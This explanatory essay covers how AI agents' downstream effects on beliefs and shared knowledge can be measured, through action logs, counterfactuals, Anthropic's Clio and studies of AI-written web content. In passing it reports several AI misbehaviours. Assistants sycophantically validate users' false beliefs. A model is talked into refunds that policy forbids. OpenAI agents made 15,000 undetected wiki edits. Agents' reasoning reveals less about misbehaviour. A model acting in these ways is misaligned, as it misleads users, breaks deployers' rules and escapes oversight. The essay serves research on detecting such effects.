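# Measuring how AI agents change public information, beliefs and shared knowledge, beyond the log of their actions

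## What an agent does, what it changes, and why the change is hard to see

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Companies, charities and public bodies use agents to answer questions, edit documents, search for information and interact with other software. The organisation that runs an agent can keep an action log that records the agent's inputs and outputs, which tools it called and when. With a good log, an investigator can reconstruct nearly everything the agent did.

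Many of an agent's important effects happen later and elsewhere. People read what it wrote, and some change their minds. Other writers copy it, and some of it ends up in reference works and later AI systems. A society's information ecosystem is the people, organisations, sources and channels through which it produces, passes on and checks information. It is hard to find out whether a particular agent has made that ecosystem better or worse. Researchers sample web pages, audit search engines, run experiments on beliefs and build simulations, but each method covers only part of the path from an agent's action to a society's shared knowledge.

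*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines an epistemic AI agent as an entity that can both pursue epistemic goals on its own, without sustained human input, and actively shape the knowledge environment outside itself. ("Epistemic" means relating to knowledge; an epistemic goal might be to acquire information or to avoid error.) Philosophers dispute whether a machine can hold a justified belief, but Marchal and colleagues set that question aside because, they argue, the impact such systems have through their dealings with people and other agents is what matters for ethics and safety. The paper discusses future agents that work as scientists, journalists and archivists, but a much simpler system could meet both conditions.

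### One wrong sentence and where it goes

In this invented case, a charity for people with glaucoma, an eye disease, runs an agent that answers 50,000 questions a month from the public and edits the charity's online guide. The agent misreads a leaflet and writes that an eye drop keeps for six weeks after opening, when the manufacturer says four. The mistake is small. Some people will use stale drops for two weeks, and perhaps a few of them will get an infection.

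The chain begins with the agent's actions. The agent opened the leaflet, wrote the sentence and saved an edit, and the log records each step to the minute. Those actions produced content, a sentence that now appears in the public guide and in several hundred private answers. The charity has copies of the guide and the answers, but not of the version a reader pasted into a patients' forum or the pharmacy blog post that reworded the advice.

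The next step is exposure, which means that a given person came across a given piece of content. The charity's web server counts visits to the guide, but a visit is weak evidence that anyone read as far as the paragraph on storage, and the server doesn't count visits to the forum. The charity's record ends roughly there. Somebody may write in to complain or click a thumbs-down, but the charity will mostly never learn who read the sentence or what they thought of it.

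Beliefs lie past that point. Some readers already knew the right figure and ignore the guide, some believe "six weeks" and repeat it to a relative, and others forget it by the evening. Shared knowledge changes when the sources people check against each other begin to agree on the error. A clinic reprints the guide, a volunteer cites it in an online encyclopedia, and a careful patient who compares three sources finds that they match. Finally, the error can feed back into AI systems when an AI company gathers the clinic's page as training text, or when the charity's own agent searches the web the following spring and finds its old mistake in four places. The log records those four pages as inputs but doesn't mark them as copies of one sentence.

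Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes a real error that spread by a similar route, though people planted it deliberately. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers released without peer review. The preprints contained obvious signs of a hoax. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and the acknowledgments thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise. That April, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini both described the condition as real, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. Some scientists then cited the preprints in their own work.

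The team could follow the error because it had coined the word "bixonimania", so any later use had to trace back to the same few documents. An ordinary mistake, such as giving six weeks instead of four, cannot be traced this way because people made it before the agent did. Even when an error is perfectly traceable, published material cannot show how many people received it from a chatbot or how many believed it.

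Marchal and colleagues warn that poorly aligned agents could cause "epistemic drift". They don't formally define the phrase, but they illustrate it with a scenario in which an agent compiling a report on market sentiment picks up a fictional social media story about a company's coming collapse and reports it as news. Other AI systems then pick up the report and spread it further. Drift in this sense would mean that shared knowledge moves away from the truth as agents learn from information to which they also contribute heavily. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) models the same loop mathematically, with an AI system that feeds information into a social network and then retrains on what the network holds. The paper argues that the loop can become unstable if the network amplifies distortions before the system retrains on them.

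A related failure may not start from a mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "shared-understanding drift", in which agents in a common environment can keep adapting to one another until their vocabulary and conventions no longer match the facts or their assigned task. This can happen even when each agent checks its input against the information it has. Reading the logs more closely may therefore not reveal the problem, because there may be no bad step to find, as there is in the eye drops case.

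### The half of the comparison that nobody can record

A downstream effect is a change in information, beliefs or shared knowledge that follows from an agent's actions but is not itself one of them. More exactly, it is a difference between two worlds: the one in which the agent ran, and the one in which it did not run or behaved differently. The second world is the counterfactual. Let Y be some quantity of interest, say the percentage of glaucoma patients who think the drops keep for six weeks. Then

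effect = Y(with the agent) − Y(without the agent)

and once the charity has launched its agent, only the first term is open to observation.

Suppose a survey a year after launch puts that first term at 20.5 per cent. To find the agent's effect, we subtract the percentage who would have believed the wrong figure without it. If 20 per cent would have believed it anyway because of an older leaflet, the agent added half a percentage point. But if many patients would otherwise have asked a worse chatbot, and 22 per cent would have ended up with the wrong figure, the effect is minus 1.5 points, and the agent did some good despite its mistake.

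The measured effect also depends on the counterfactual. Comparing the agent with no agent at all helps the charity decide whether to run one. Comparing it with an agent that read the leaflet correctly shows the effect of the error. The two results can have opposite signs, since an agent that misread the leaflet may still be better than no agent.

More detailed logging does not help with the second term, the counterfactual, because a log records only what happened. The charity could run last year's questions through a corrected agent, which is worth doing and gives a fair estimate of how the content would have differed. But it cannot observe how the patients would have responded to the corrected answers.

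Researchers instead use a comparison with people, places or months that the agent did not reach but that otherwise resemble those it did. The simplest comparison is with a baseline, a measurement of the same quantity from before the change under study. This is risky because other things change between the two dates. Comparison groups are also less reliable when a copied sentence reaches people who never used the agent, which statisticians call interference.

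### What gets in the way

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warned in *Visibility into AI Agents* of "delayed and diffuse impacts". Impacts can be delayed when users give agents goals that take a long time to reach. The paper roughly defines an impact as diffuse if it is hard to observe and appears mainly in the aggregate of many cases. Their example is an agent that handles a company's hiring: it screens CVs, conducts interviews, chooses whom to hire and later analyses how the recruits perform. A bias in such an agent could be hard to identify and become entrenched, and its worst effects might be visible only to someone who looked across many companies.

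An agent's effects may appear after it is gone, or after its user has replaced it with another agent that inherited its memory. Chan and colleagues therefore think that organisations may have to keep logs well beyond an agent's lifetime and combine them with the logs of its successors. Even logs kept that long would not cover some slower effects. Marchal and colleagues expect that the loss of human skill through reliance on AI may take years to show, and they add that rapid change in the technology threatens the validity of any study long enough to detect it. The results of such a study may describe systems that few people still use.

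A harm can affect many people and still be hard to detect if it is spread thinly. Suppose the half-point rise among glaucoma patients happened in a country with 500,000 of them. Then 2,500 more people would have a wrong belief about their medicine, enough for a charity to care about. But a pollster would need answers from about 100,000 patients before the launch and another 100,000 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 20.5 per cent at the conventional 5 per cent significance level. The charity can't count on patients to report the problem either, since those who believe the sentence have no reason to complain about it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation encountered the same difficulty when it held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers on monitoring AI after release. Its report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*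 (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), passes on the question of how databases of AI incidents can capture a harm that is spread over thousands of people and perhaps unobservable in any one of them.

Most of the chain also runs on other people's systems. Chan and colleagues distinguish the deployer, who operates the agent and can in principle see all its inputs and outputs, from the provider of a tool or service, who sees only the requests that reach it. Neither can see the forum, the clinic or another AI company's training data. The organisations that hold such data may not want to share it, and are sometimes not legally allowed to.

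Even with all the data in one place, it is hard to tell what caused a change because many causes act at once. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with evacuation before a disaster. The paper came out of a workshop at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Counting who left and who stayed is fairly easy, but finding out why is much harder. In past disasters, people stayed because the order never reached them, because they did not understand the instructions or because they could not afford to go. Pets and disabled relatives also affected the decision. A false AI-written message about shelters would be one more possible cause, and researchers would have to account for the others before they could blame the message.

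Baselines are often missing because nobody thought to collect them. Lai and colleagues find that online scams have comparatively good baselines, because people were already tracking fraud losses before generative AI arrived. Baselines for influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion) are poor, since most earlier work on them consists of unsystematic case studies. Testing the fear that fabricated papers will erode scientific knowledge requires knowing how many unreliable papers journals used to reject or retract, and what the public used to think of scientific articles. Retractions are listed in databases, but editors hold the records of rejections. Some baselines can be recovered later, for example from an old version of a page in a web archive, but it is mostly impossible to recover what people believed last year.

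Privacy limits how far anyone can trace an agent's effects on a person. To connect an answer with a later belief, a researcher has to know who received the answer and then find that person again. Chan and colleagues point out that if agents stand in for people in many activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their users, and that governments or companies could use such records for surveillance. They also note that some deployers sell access with a promise not to store any inputs or outputs. A charity that deals with patients has good reason to want such a promise, but it then has less evidence of the agent's effects.

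Measurement also depends on who wants it done. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored public reports about AI models from 0 to 3 for how much detail they gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The scores measure how fully a report describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. One developer the team interviewed said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, are harder to evaluate than these seven subjects, and Reuel and colleagues left them out of scope because they depend on how somebody deploys the model. Rao and colleagues likewise confined their report to AI systems and the components around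 them, and left out societal indicators to keep the work tractable. Both choices are reasonable, but they reflect a general tendency to search where data are easy to get, which participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' report called the streetlight effect.

An organisation may also dislike what it finds. The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) reports a dispute over Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen examined what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to the filings, people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then called off further work. Meta's spokesman said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. The underlying documents were not public when the story appeared, so outsiders could not judge between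 the two accounts. On either account, Meta was able to run the comparison and also decided whether it continued.

### When an effect is within reach

Lai and colleagues began with a review of 86 articles and reports, published between 2019 and 2024, on the harms that generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) might do to the information environment. Just over a third raised concerns about damage to democratic decision-making. Only nine claimed to measure an impact. In those nine, researchers asked people whether they could tell AI content from human content, asked how much they trusted their own ability to do so, or tested whether exposure to AI content affected their memory. All nine were one-off laboratory studies on a narrow range of topics and media. Two more publications proposed ways to measure effects on a whole society, for instance by tracking trust over time.

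That tally is now out of date, since by March 2026 Marchal and colleagues could cite several studies of how AI affects political beliefs and preferences. The limitation that the Carnegie group saw in laboratory work still applies. An experiment isolates one piece of content as the cause of a belief, but outside the laboratory, people who already hold opinions see many pieces of content, repeatedly and through different channels.

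The workshop's sixteen participants, a mix of AI-abuse investigators and researchers experienced in measuring change, worked through seven feared outcomes, from scams to false information in elections. They returned to four questions that any serious study would have to answer. Can the researchers reliably detect that AI produced the content? In six of the seven cases, the study depended on this. What is the baseline? Is the system under study controlled, like a court or a hospital, or sprawling, like a democracy? What else influences the outcome, and how will the study account for it?

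A hospital that uses AI to help with diagnosis is a good place to study the AI's effects. The hospital can record each use, and its electronic patient records include patients' later health and go back to the years before the AI arrived. Researchers can count how often doctors follow the AI's suggestions and check whether bad outcomes are more or less common when doctors use it. A correlation wouldn't be enough to establish an effect, because doctors may use the AI mainly for their hardest cases. A fair test would need to compare patients who were equally ill. This problem is familiar in medical research, and the data to address it exist.

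If the patient asked a chatbot at home instead, most of what made the hospital study possible would be missing, even if the disease and the advice were identical. The answer may appear only on the patient's screen. The patient may also have consulted a friend and two websites, and may be unable to confirm later that AI influenced the decision whether to see a doctor. Lai and colleagues conclude that a study would need AI companies and health services to link their records, with serious consequences for privacy.

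The invented charity is like the hospital when patients use its own guide and answers, because every use is on record, but once the sentence about eye drops reaches the forum, the charity is like someone studying the patient at home. It could improve that position cheaply before launch by saving dated copies of the guide and of the pages that draw on it, and by asking a sample of patients a few factual questions, to be repeated a year later. With a thousand patients in each round, the survey would have a good chance of detecting a shift of five percentage points but would almost certainly miss a shift of half a point.

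## What developers and deployers can learn from their own records

An agent's operator has better evidence about the start of the chain than anyone is likely to have about the rest of it. Here is an invented entry from the glaucoma charity's action log for the edit that introduced the mistake about eye drops.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 March, 10:42:07 |
| Identifier | guide-editor, session 8841, step 6 |
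| Model version | supplier's February release |
| Request | Update the storage section from the maker's leaflet |
| Tool calls | Open document; edit page |
| Page read | Leaflet, page 2: "Use within 4 weeks of opening" |
| Text written | "Once opened, the drops keep for six weeks." |
| Result | Saved as revision 317 of the guide |

If the log stored the leaflet's words, an investigator can compare them with what the agent wrote and see what went wrong. With only a web address, the investigator would find whatever the manufacturer publishes there today. The identifier lets an investigator find the five steps before this one and any later edits from the same session. The model version matters because suppliers often replace their models, and a rerun on a newer model would test a different system.

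*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a full log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs include the task, the available tools and any standing instructions. The operator, the maker of the surrounding software and the model's supplier may each have written some of these, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent was given. The execution is a loop in which the model writes some reasoning, calls a tool and receives the result, sometimes for thousands of steps. The outputs are whatever the agent finally submits.

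Signs of trouble often appear in an agent's written reasoning before they appear in its actions, but that reasoning may be becoming less informative. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* that OpenAI's tests of its Astra model found a substantial decline in how much the reasoning reveals about potential misbehaviour.

### Who holds which part of the record

In 2024, Chan and colleagues assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to find out where agents are operating and what they do.

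An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's output showing that an agent produced it, and perhaps which one. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to another company's software. It could also carry what the paper calls an agent card, with details such as who built the agent, whom it works for, which tools it can use and how the underlying system did in tests. If the charity's agent edited an online encyclopedia under such an identifier, the encyclopedia's volunteers could find all of its edits at once. But if a patient retyped the agent's advice in a forum, the identifier would be lost.

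Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens, usually with software, and stepping in if necessary. It doesn't require keeping a record, which makes it attractive to customers with confidential information. Chan and colleagues thought it best suited to clear rules, such as limits on spending or on the tools an agent may use. A monitor enforcing such rules would probably have allowed the eye drops sentence, because the agent had permission to edit the guide and the sentence looks harmless.

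Activity logs, the paper's term for action logs, can hold anything from a brief summary to every input and output. More detailed logs cost more to store and analyse. Chan and colleagues presented all three measures as options that needed further study and did not call for their immediate adoption.

The charity, as deployer, can keep everything in the table. The firm that hosts the guide sees only the edit, and the AI company that serves the model may have promised to store nothing. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses. Chan and colleagues thought this might help it notice very large deployments of agents, though it doesn't show what the agents wrote. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own machine may leave no record with anyone else until the agent contacts an outside service.

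Customers are starting to hold some of these records themselves. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, announced a system that looks for misuse while storing the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. This helps confidentiality, but a researcher who wanted to know what many organisations' agents had told the public about one medicine might have to ask each organisation separately.

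### Plenty of logs and no outcomes

Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody should trust a test of an agent without reading the logs. Most agent benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) report only whether the agent passed or failed. But an agent can pass by finding the answers online, or fail because the test is broken.

Their main example is the airline part of the τ-Bench benchmark, in which an agent plays a customer service worker who has to follow a policy document while a simulated customer makes requests. Thirteen models had, on average, only a 20.8 per cent chance of completing a task on all of five attempts. The team looked for tasks that almost every model failed, used language models to compare the logs with the official answers, and then checked each task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Some had official answers that contradicted the airline's own policy, some had ambiguous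 instructions, and others had errors in the database or the grading. On the 25 sound tasks, the average was 40.0 per cent.

The logs also showed a difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, which had roughly equal scores. A persistent customer was about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into a credit, refund or upgrade that the policy forbade.

Kirgis and colleagues do not claim that log analysis is enough to make a test trustworthy. Language models do much of the log reading, so people have to check a sample of the labels. The paper advises against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one, because a behaviour that often comes before a failure may not have caused it. Its argument also concerns tests, where someone has decided in advance what counts as success.

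The benchmark builders had data on outcomes but neglected the logs. A deployer who cares about downstream effects, such as the charity, has logs but no direct record of the outcomes, because they are changes in what its readers know and believe.

The charity can still borrow the method by having a nurse take a random sample of the agent's answers, compare each with the page the agent had read, and count the mismatches. If she checked 1,000 answers and found nothing wrong, the charity could be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate was below 0.3 per cent. At 50,000 answers a month, up to 150 could still be wrong. This would be a sound measurement of the content the agent produces, and it would take the nurse perhaps a couple of weeks.

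### Summarising conversations by the million

A large AI company handles too many conversations for people to read them all, and many contain private information. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which Claude reads the conversations and Anthropic's staff see only summaries of groups of them.

Clio first has a model answer set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done. A glaucoma patient's message about a bottle opened five weeks ago might become "user asks whether an opened eye medicine is still safe". Another model turns that sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups the sentences. It places a chosen number of centre points among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre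 to the average position of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a short summary. Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy that staff can browse, from a few dozen broad headings down to thousands of narrow ones.

To protect privacy, Clio instructs the models to omit private information when they summarise a conversation and when they describe a group. It discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes any group whose summary still reveals private information. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from a set of published summaries and failed. However, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, used synthetic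 medical chats on a local copy of Clio to show that its protections can fail under deliberate attack.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. In a test on 19,476 made-up conversations whose topics the team already knew, Clio sorted 94 per cent into the right topic category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing.

Clio is especially good at finding patterns that no single conversation reveals. In one case, it found a large group of conversations in which many different accounts asked for search engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules individually, but the company investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together, and removed them. For safety work like this, Anthropic drops some of the privacy protections and can trace a result back to an account. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge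 that Clio cannot show how conversations translate into actions or effects in the world, so Anthropic could not use it to find out whether any of the material from these conversations had risen in search results or whether anybody had read it.

Summaries also lose the detail that matters in the eye drops case. They would group patients who were told "six weeks" with patients who were told "four weeks", because both asked about storage. To separate them, someone at the charity would have to ask which figure the agent gave, and would probably think to do that only after suspecting a mistake.

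Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders design studies with it. In a pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May of that year. The Stanford group found that people usually adapted what Claude wrote rather than using it word for word. If so, anyone who searches the web for the exact sentences in a log will miss much of what came from them. METR is trying to measure a counterfactual. It has Claude estimate how long a coding task would have taken without AI, then compares that with the time the task took. Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. This is encouraging, but coding time without AI is far easier to estimate than what a patient would have believed without it.

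The outside partners never saw the conversations, and neither did Anthropic's staff when using the tool for research. A badly worded question can therefore put conversations in misleading categories without anybody noticing. The partners tested their questions on a public collection of chats, where they could check the answers. But those chats were more casual than Claude's usual traffic, and some questions that worked on them failed on Claude's conversations.

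None of these studies covers an agent like the charity's. The pilot and the usage figures that Tamkin and colleagues published both excluded organisations' accounts and everyone who reaches Claude through a programming interface, which is how a charity would typically build its own agent. The nearest public evidence concerns Claude Code, a programming agent. One Anthropic analysis covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. Another weakness is that so much of this evidence comes from one company. Other providers have built similar systems, but Annamalai and colleagues tested Clio partly because the other systems lacked the documentation the researchers needed.

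### From a worrying conversation to a changed belief

Of the studies built on Clio, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring beliefs. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

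It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what someone values, so the team mostly measured the potential for distortion. Reality distortion potential means that a conversation could lead a user to false beliefs. Value judgment distortion potential arises when a user delegates moral judgments to the AI, for instance by asking it whether they are a good person. Action distortion potential arises when a user delegates decisions or actions that involve their values, such as what to write to a partner during a break-up.

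A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from none to severe. For reality distortion, letting a mistaken statistic pass counts as mild, endorsing a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information as severe.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of at least one kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those on health, and under 1 per cent of those on software development.

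The team then looked for signs that the potential had been realised. For beliefs, these were statements such as "you've opened my eyes" and reports of acting on false beliefs. Some users had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted people they took to be conspirators. The model found such signs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, roughly 720 of the 1.5 million. It found signs of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018 per cent, often from people who regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. It found no signs of distorted value judgments.

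A conversation of this sort may reveal little about whether a user's beliefs changed. Suppose a user says their neighbours are following them, the assistant agrees, and the user thanks it for confirming everything. The user may already have been convinced. Sharma and colleagues' results make this likely in many cases, because the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which the assistant endorses what the user already thinks, and outright fabrication was rare. The user may also have been testing the chatbot, or writing a story without saying so. The neighbours may really be following them, and the model that rates the transcript usually has nothing else to check the claim against. Even a sincere, false and new belief might last only a few days, and the user might have picked up the same idea from a forum if Claude had refused to agree. Researchers need a comparison group to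 settle that last point, and no collection of transcripts contains one.

The records would also miss many real changes. Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably a lower bound, because a person who acts on bad advice may never come back to say so. Most of the charity's patients who acted on bad advice would not come back to report it.

I would trust the lower bound more if false alarms were certain to be very rare.

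The signs appeared in fewer than one conversation in 2,000, so if the model had wrongly marked just one in 4,000, about half of the 720 would be mistakes. When the team checked the severity ratings against human ones, over 95 per cent fell within one step, but on a four-step scale that check is too coarse to rule out such rare errors. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

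The descriptions of groups need more caution than the rates. Anthropic warns that they can "assume the worst", partly because Clio's instructions encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly. Claude can describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without hedges as "overconfidence". If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where none exists. The severity scales in Sharma and colleagues' study avoid this by including "none" as an option.

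A deployer that relies on users' ratings to catch this problem could easily conclude that things are going well. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Worrying conversations became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not say whether the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

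Anthropic's researchers have several reasons for doing this work anyway. Tamkin and colleagues value Clio for finding uses and risks that nobody had thought to test for, and they treat its output as leads for further investigation. Small rates can also add up to many conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. Anthropic also uses such research to change Claude's behaviour, write new evaluations and improve its products, according to its *Societal Impacts* page. This last reason is the most persuasive, because a company can decide that its assistant should stop confirming persecution stories even if it doesn't know how many users believed the assistant.

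Usage records can also give a rough upper limit on one route of influence. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75 per cent of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01 per cent, which would be at most 25 conversations in a sample of that size. Direct voting advice from Claude was therefore rare that week. The figures are much weaker evidence about any influence on the larger group who asked where candidates stood and drew their own conclusions.

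Developers could learn more by following people beyond the conversation. Anthropic tells participants in its interview studies that it may combine their answers with summaries of how they use Claude and compare answers across interviews to see how their views change. This could link use of Claude to later opinions, at least among people who volunteer, but it would lack a comparison with similar people who had not used Claude.

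### Changes that outsiders notice

The first public evidence of what an agent did sometimes comes from outside the company that ran it. In *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that outside researchers had found more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents made to a dormant German programming wiki in May and June 2026, and that the edits had gone undetected until late August. According to Nolan, OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it.

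This single case shows that agents can alter a public record on that scale without anyone raising the alarm for months, which one could reasonably have doubted before. It also gives investigators something definite to look for elsewhere, and shows that a company's private records are of little use to the public if the company does not report what is in them.

But one case can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many other sites agents have edited, or how many agents could have made such edits and didn't. The cases people discover are also likely to be the conspicuous ones. Wikis generally keep a dated history of changes, and 15,000 edits to a little-used site will look odd to anyone who checks the history, but one plausible sentence about eye drops on a busy page would look like any other edit. The number of edits also doesn't measure harm. A dormant wiki has few readers,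 so a single wrong figure on a popular medical page could mislead more people than all 15,000 edits.

If a clinic wrote to the charity to ask why its reprinted guide conflicted with the leaflet, the charity would know that the sentence had been copied. It could confirm from its log where the sentence came from, but it would have to search the web to find out how many other copies there were.

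## Sampling the web to measure how much AI writes and what changes with it

The charity could search the web for copies of its sentence about eye drops, but no such search would find everything that AI systems have written. Researchers instead draw a sample of web pages and estimate the prevalence of AI text, meaning the true share of pages that contain it. They don't need records from AI companies to do this, but they can't link the text to a particular system, because the sample mixes pages that an agent published on its own with pages that a person drafted in a chatbot or only asked a chatbot to polish.

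Measuring how much of the web AI writes, and what changes with it, depends on a detector, a program that scores a text by how closely it resembles AI writing. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human-written texts that it does not flag. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 misses a fifth of the AI-written texts and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the human-written ones.

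### From flagged pages to a true share

The pages that a detector flags are a mixture of AI pages that it caught and human pages that it got wrong:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

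If the detector above flags 10 per cent of a sample, the true share is 0.07 / 0.77, or about 9.1 per cent, so the missed AI pages and the false alarms nearly cancel out. If it flags 3.5 per cent, the true share is 0.005 / 0.77, or about 0.6 per cent, and roughly 85 per cent of the flags are false alarms. When AI text is rare, most flags are false alarms, and the same problem makes it hard to measure the rare signs of false beliefs in Claude's conversations. If the detector flags less than 3 per cent, the formula gives a negative share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction to compare reviews of scientific papers, sets such results to zero.

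A weak detector also makes the corrected share less certain. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula in which the variance of the corrected share grows with the inverse square of the denominator. With a denominator of 0.77, a one-point error in the flagged share becomes a 1.3-point error in the corrected share. If the sensitivity fell to 0.40, the denominator would be 0.37 and the same error would become 2.7 points.

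Researchers can measure a detector's specificity on old pages. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so nearly every flag on a page from 2020 is a false alarm. Elazar and Antoniak (*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, 2026) measured specificity this way on scientific preprints, then assumed that their detector missed almost no AI-written text. Sensitivity is much harder to measure because nobody has a large collection of real web pages known to be AI-written. Researchers have to generate test texts and hope that the detector does equally well on the web.

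### Five million pages from seventy-one crawls

In October 2026, Visokay, Pan and colleagues applied this reasoning to 5.1 million web pages in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They drew the pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit that scans the public web roughly once a month and archives what it finds. They used all 71 crawls from January 2019 to August 2026 and counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text after removing menus and other standard page elements.

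A simple random sample would contain few pages from the most linked-to sites. The team therefore ranked web domains by PageRank, which scores a domain by how many other domains link to it and how important those domains are. They split the ranking into six tiers and included every domain in the top tier, which has about 900, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. The bottom tier holds 90 per cent of all domains, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. In each crawl they aimed to draw 20,000 domains. They sampled pages at random within each domain, then weighted the results to match the make-up of the whole crawl.

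Open Pangram, a detector trained on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated text, scored every page. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, scored only pages containing English. The team wanted detectors whose mistakes were unrelated, so that agreement between them would be informative. Out of 1.77 million old English-language pages, both detectors wrongly flagged the same 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

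The team estimated false-positive rates from the 30 crawls from before 2022. Open Pangram flagged 4.5 per cent of the old pages that were only in English and 28.5 per cent of those that mixed English with another language. These flags seem to have been mistakes, because Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same developer, flagged 2 of 20,100 old pages, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. The team estimated sensitivity from collections of labelled texts. Open Pangram detected about 72 per cent of the fully AI-generated English texts in one large collection, but only 36 per cent of AI texts in other languages.

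The simple correction treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed numbers. Visokay and colleagues instead used a Bayesian model, which starts with a plausible range for each unknown quantity and narrows each range to the values that best fit the data. The model allows the detectors' error rates to differ between kinds of page and estimates them together with the prevalence, so uncertainty about the error rates widens the final interval.

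The model's estimate of the prevalence in August 2026 was 23.6 per cent (95 per cent interval 22.9 to 24.4). The estimated prevalence rose by 0.2 percentage points a year up to February 2023, by 4.6 points a year from then to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

| Group of pages, August 2026 | Estimated share with AI-generated or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| Most central tier | 11.6% |
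| Least central tier | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

The two least central tiers contain about 71 per cent of pages and account for about 79 per cent of the growth since December 2021. The pattern across tiers hardly changed when the team gave every tier the same mix of languages, page lengths and domain types.

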